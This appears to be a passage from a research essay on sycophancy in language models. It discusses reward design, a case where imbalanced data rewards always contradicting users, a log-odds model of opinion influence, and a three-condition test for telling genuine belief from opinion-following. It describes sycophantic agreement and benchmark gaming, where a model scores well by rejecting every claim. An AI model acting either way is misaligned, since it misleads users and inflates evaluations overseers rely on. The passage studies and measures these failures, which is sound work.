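There is also little sign that the training reduced sycophancy. On the benchmark's official sycophancy test, the model's score rose from 14.6 to 19.5 per cent, a gain that could be due to chance. On another official test, which asks the model to disprove statements, its score rose from 40.4 to 86.9 per cent. But both tests contain only false statements, so a model could do well on the second by rejecting everything. The starting model also wasn't chosen because human feedback had made it sycophantic. The experiment shows that outcome rewards can improve a model's verdicts, but not that they undo the effects of RLHF.

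Poorly balanced training data could teach a model to contradict users. Suppose users are wrong in 80 per cent of the training examples, and the model's own belief is right 70 per cent of the time. Always contradicting the user earns an average of 0.8 points per question, while answering with its own belief earns 0.7, so the model is rewarded more for contradiction. If users are wrong 10 per cent of the time once the model is in use, a model that always contradicts them will be right on 10 per cent of questions. If the training data is balanced so that users are wrong in half the examples, contradiction earns 0.5 and the model's own belief still earns 0.7.

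Cheng and colleagues' matched pairs remove this incentive. The two verdicts also earned the same reward, which avoids a problem Bottman and Oblomkov ran into. When they rewarded one verdict too highly, their models called correct programs buggy. The agreement penalty proposed by Shapira and colleagues carries a similar risk. It applies only when the user's belief is false. If developers applied it to every prompt, it would also penalize the model for agreeing with users who were right.

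A model that contradicts the user still depends on the user's opinion. If the log-odds of answering "yes" are $\alpha b + \beta h$, where $h$ now stands for the user's opinion, changing $\beta$ from 2 to -2 turns agreement into contradiction. The opinion has just as much influence, but in the opposite direction, so an unlabelled search could return the same feature in both models. A test that counted only agreement with false claims would give the contradicting model a perfect score.

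The experimenter can detect this by putting each claim to the model three times, once with a user who believes it, once with a user who denies it, and once with no stated opinion. Half of the claims should be true. A model that follows its own belief will usually give the same answer all three times, while a model that contradicts the user will change its answer when the user's opinion changes. Steering along the user-opinion direction should show the same difference, as long as the experimenter records whether each intervention moves the answer towards the user's view or away from it.
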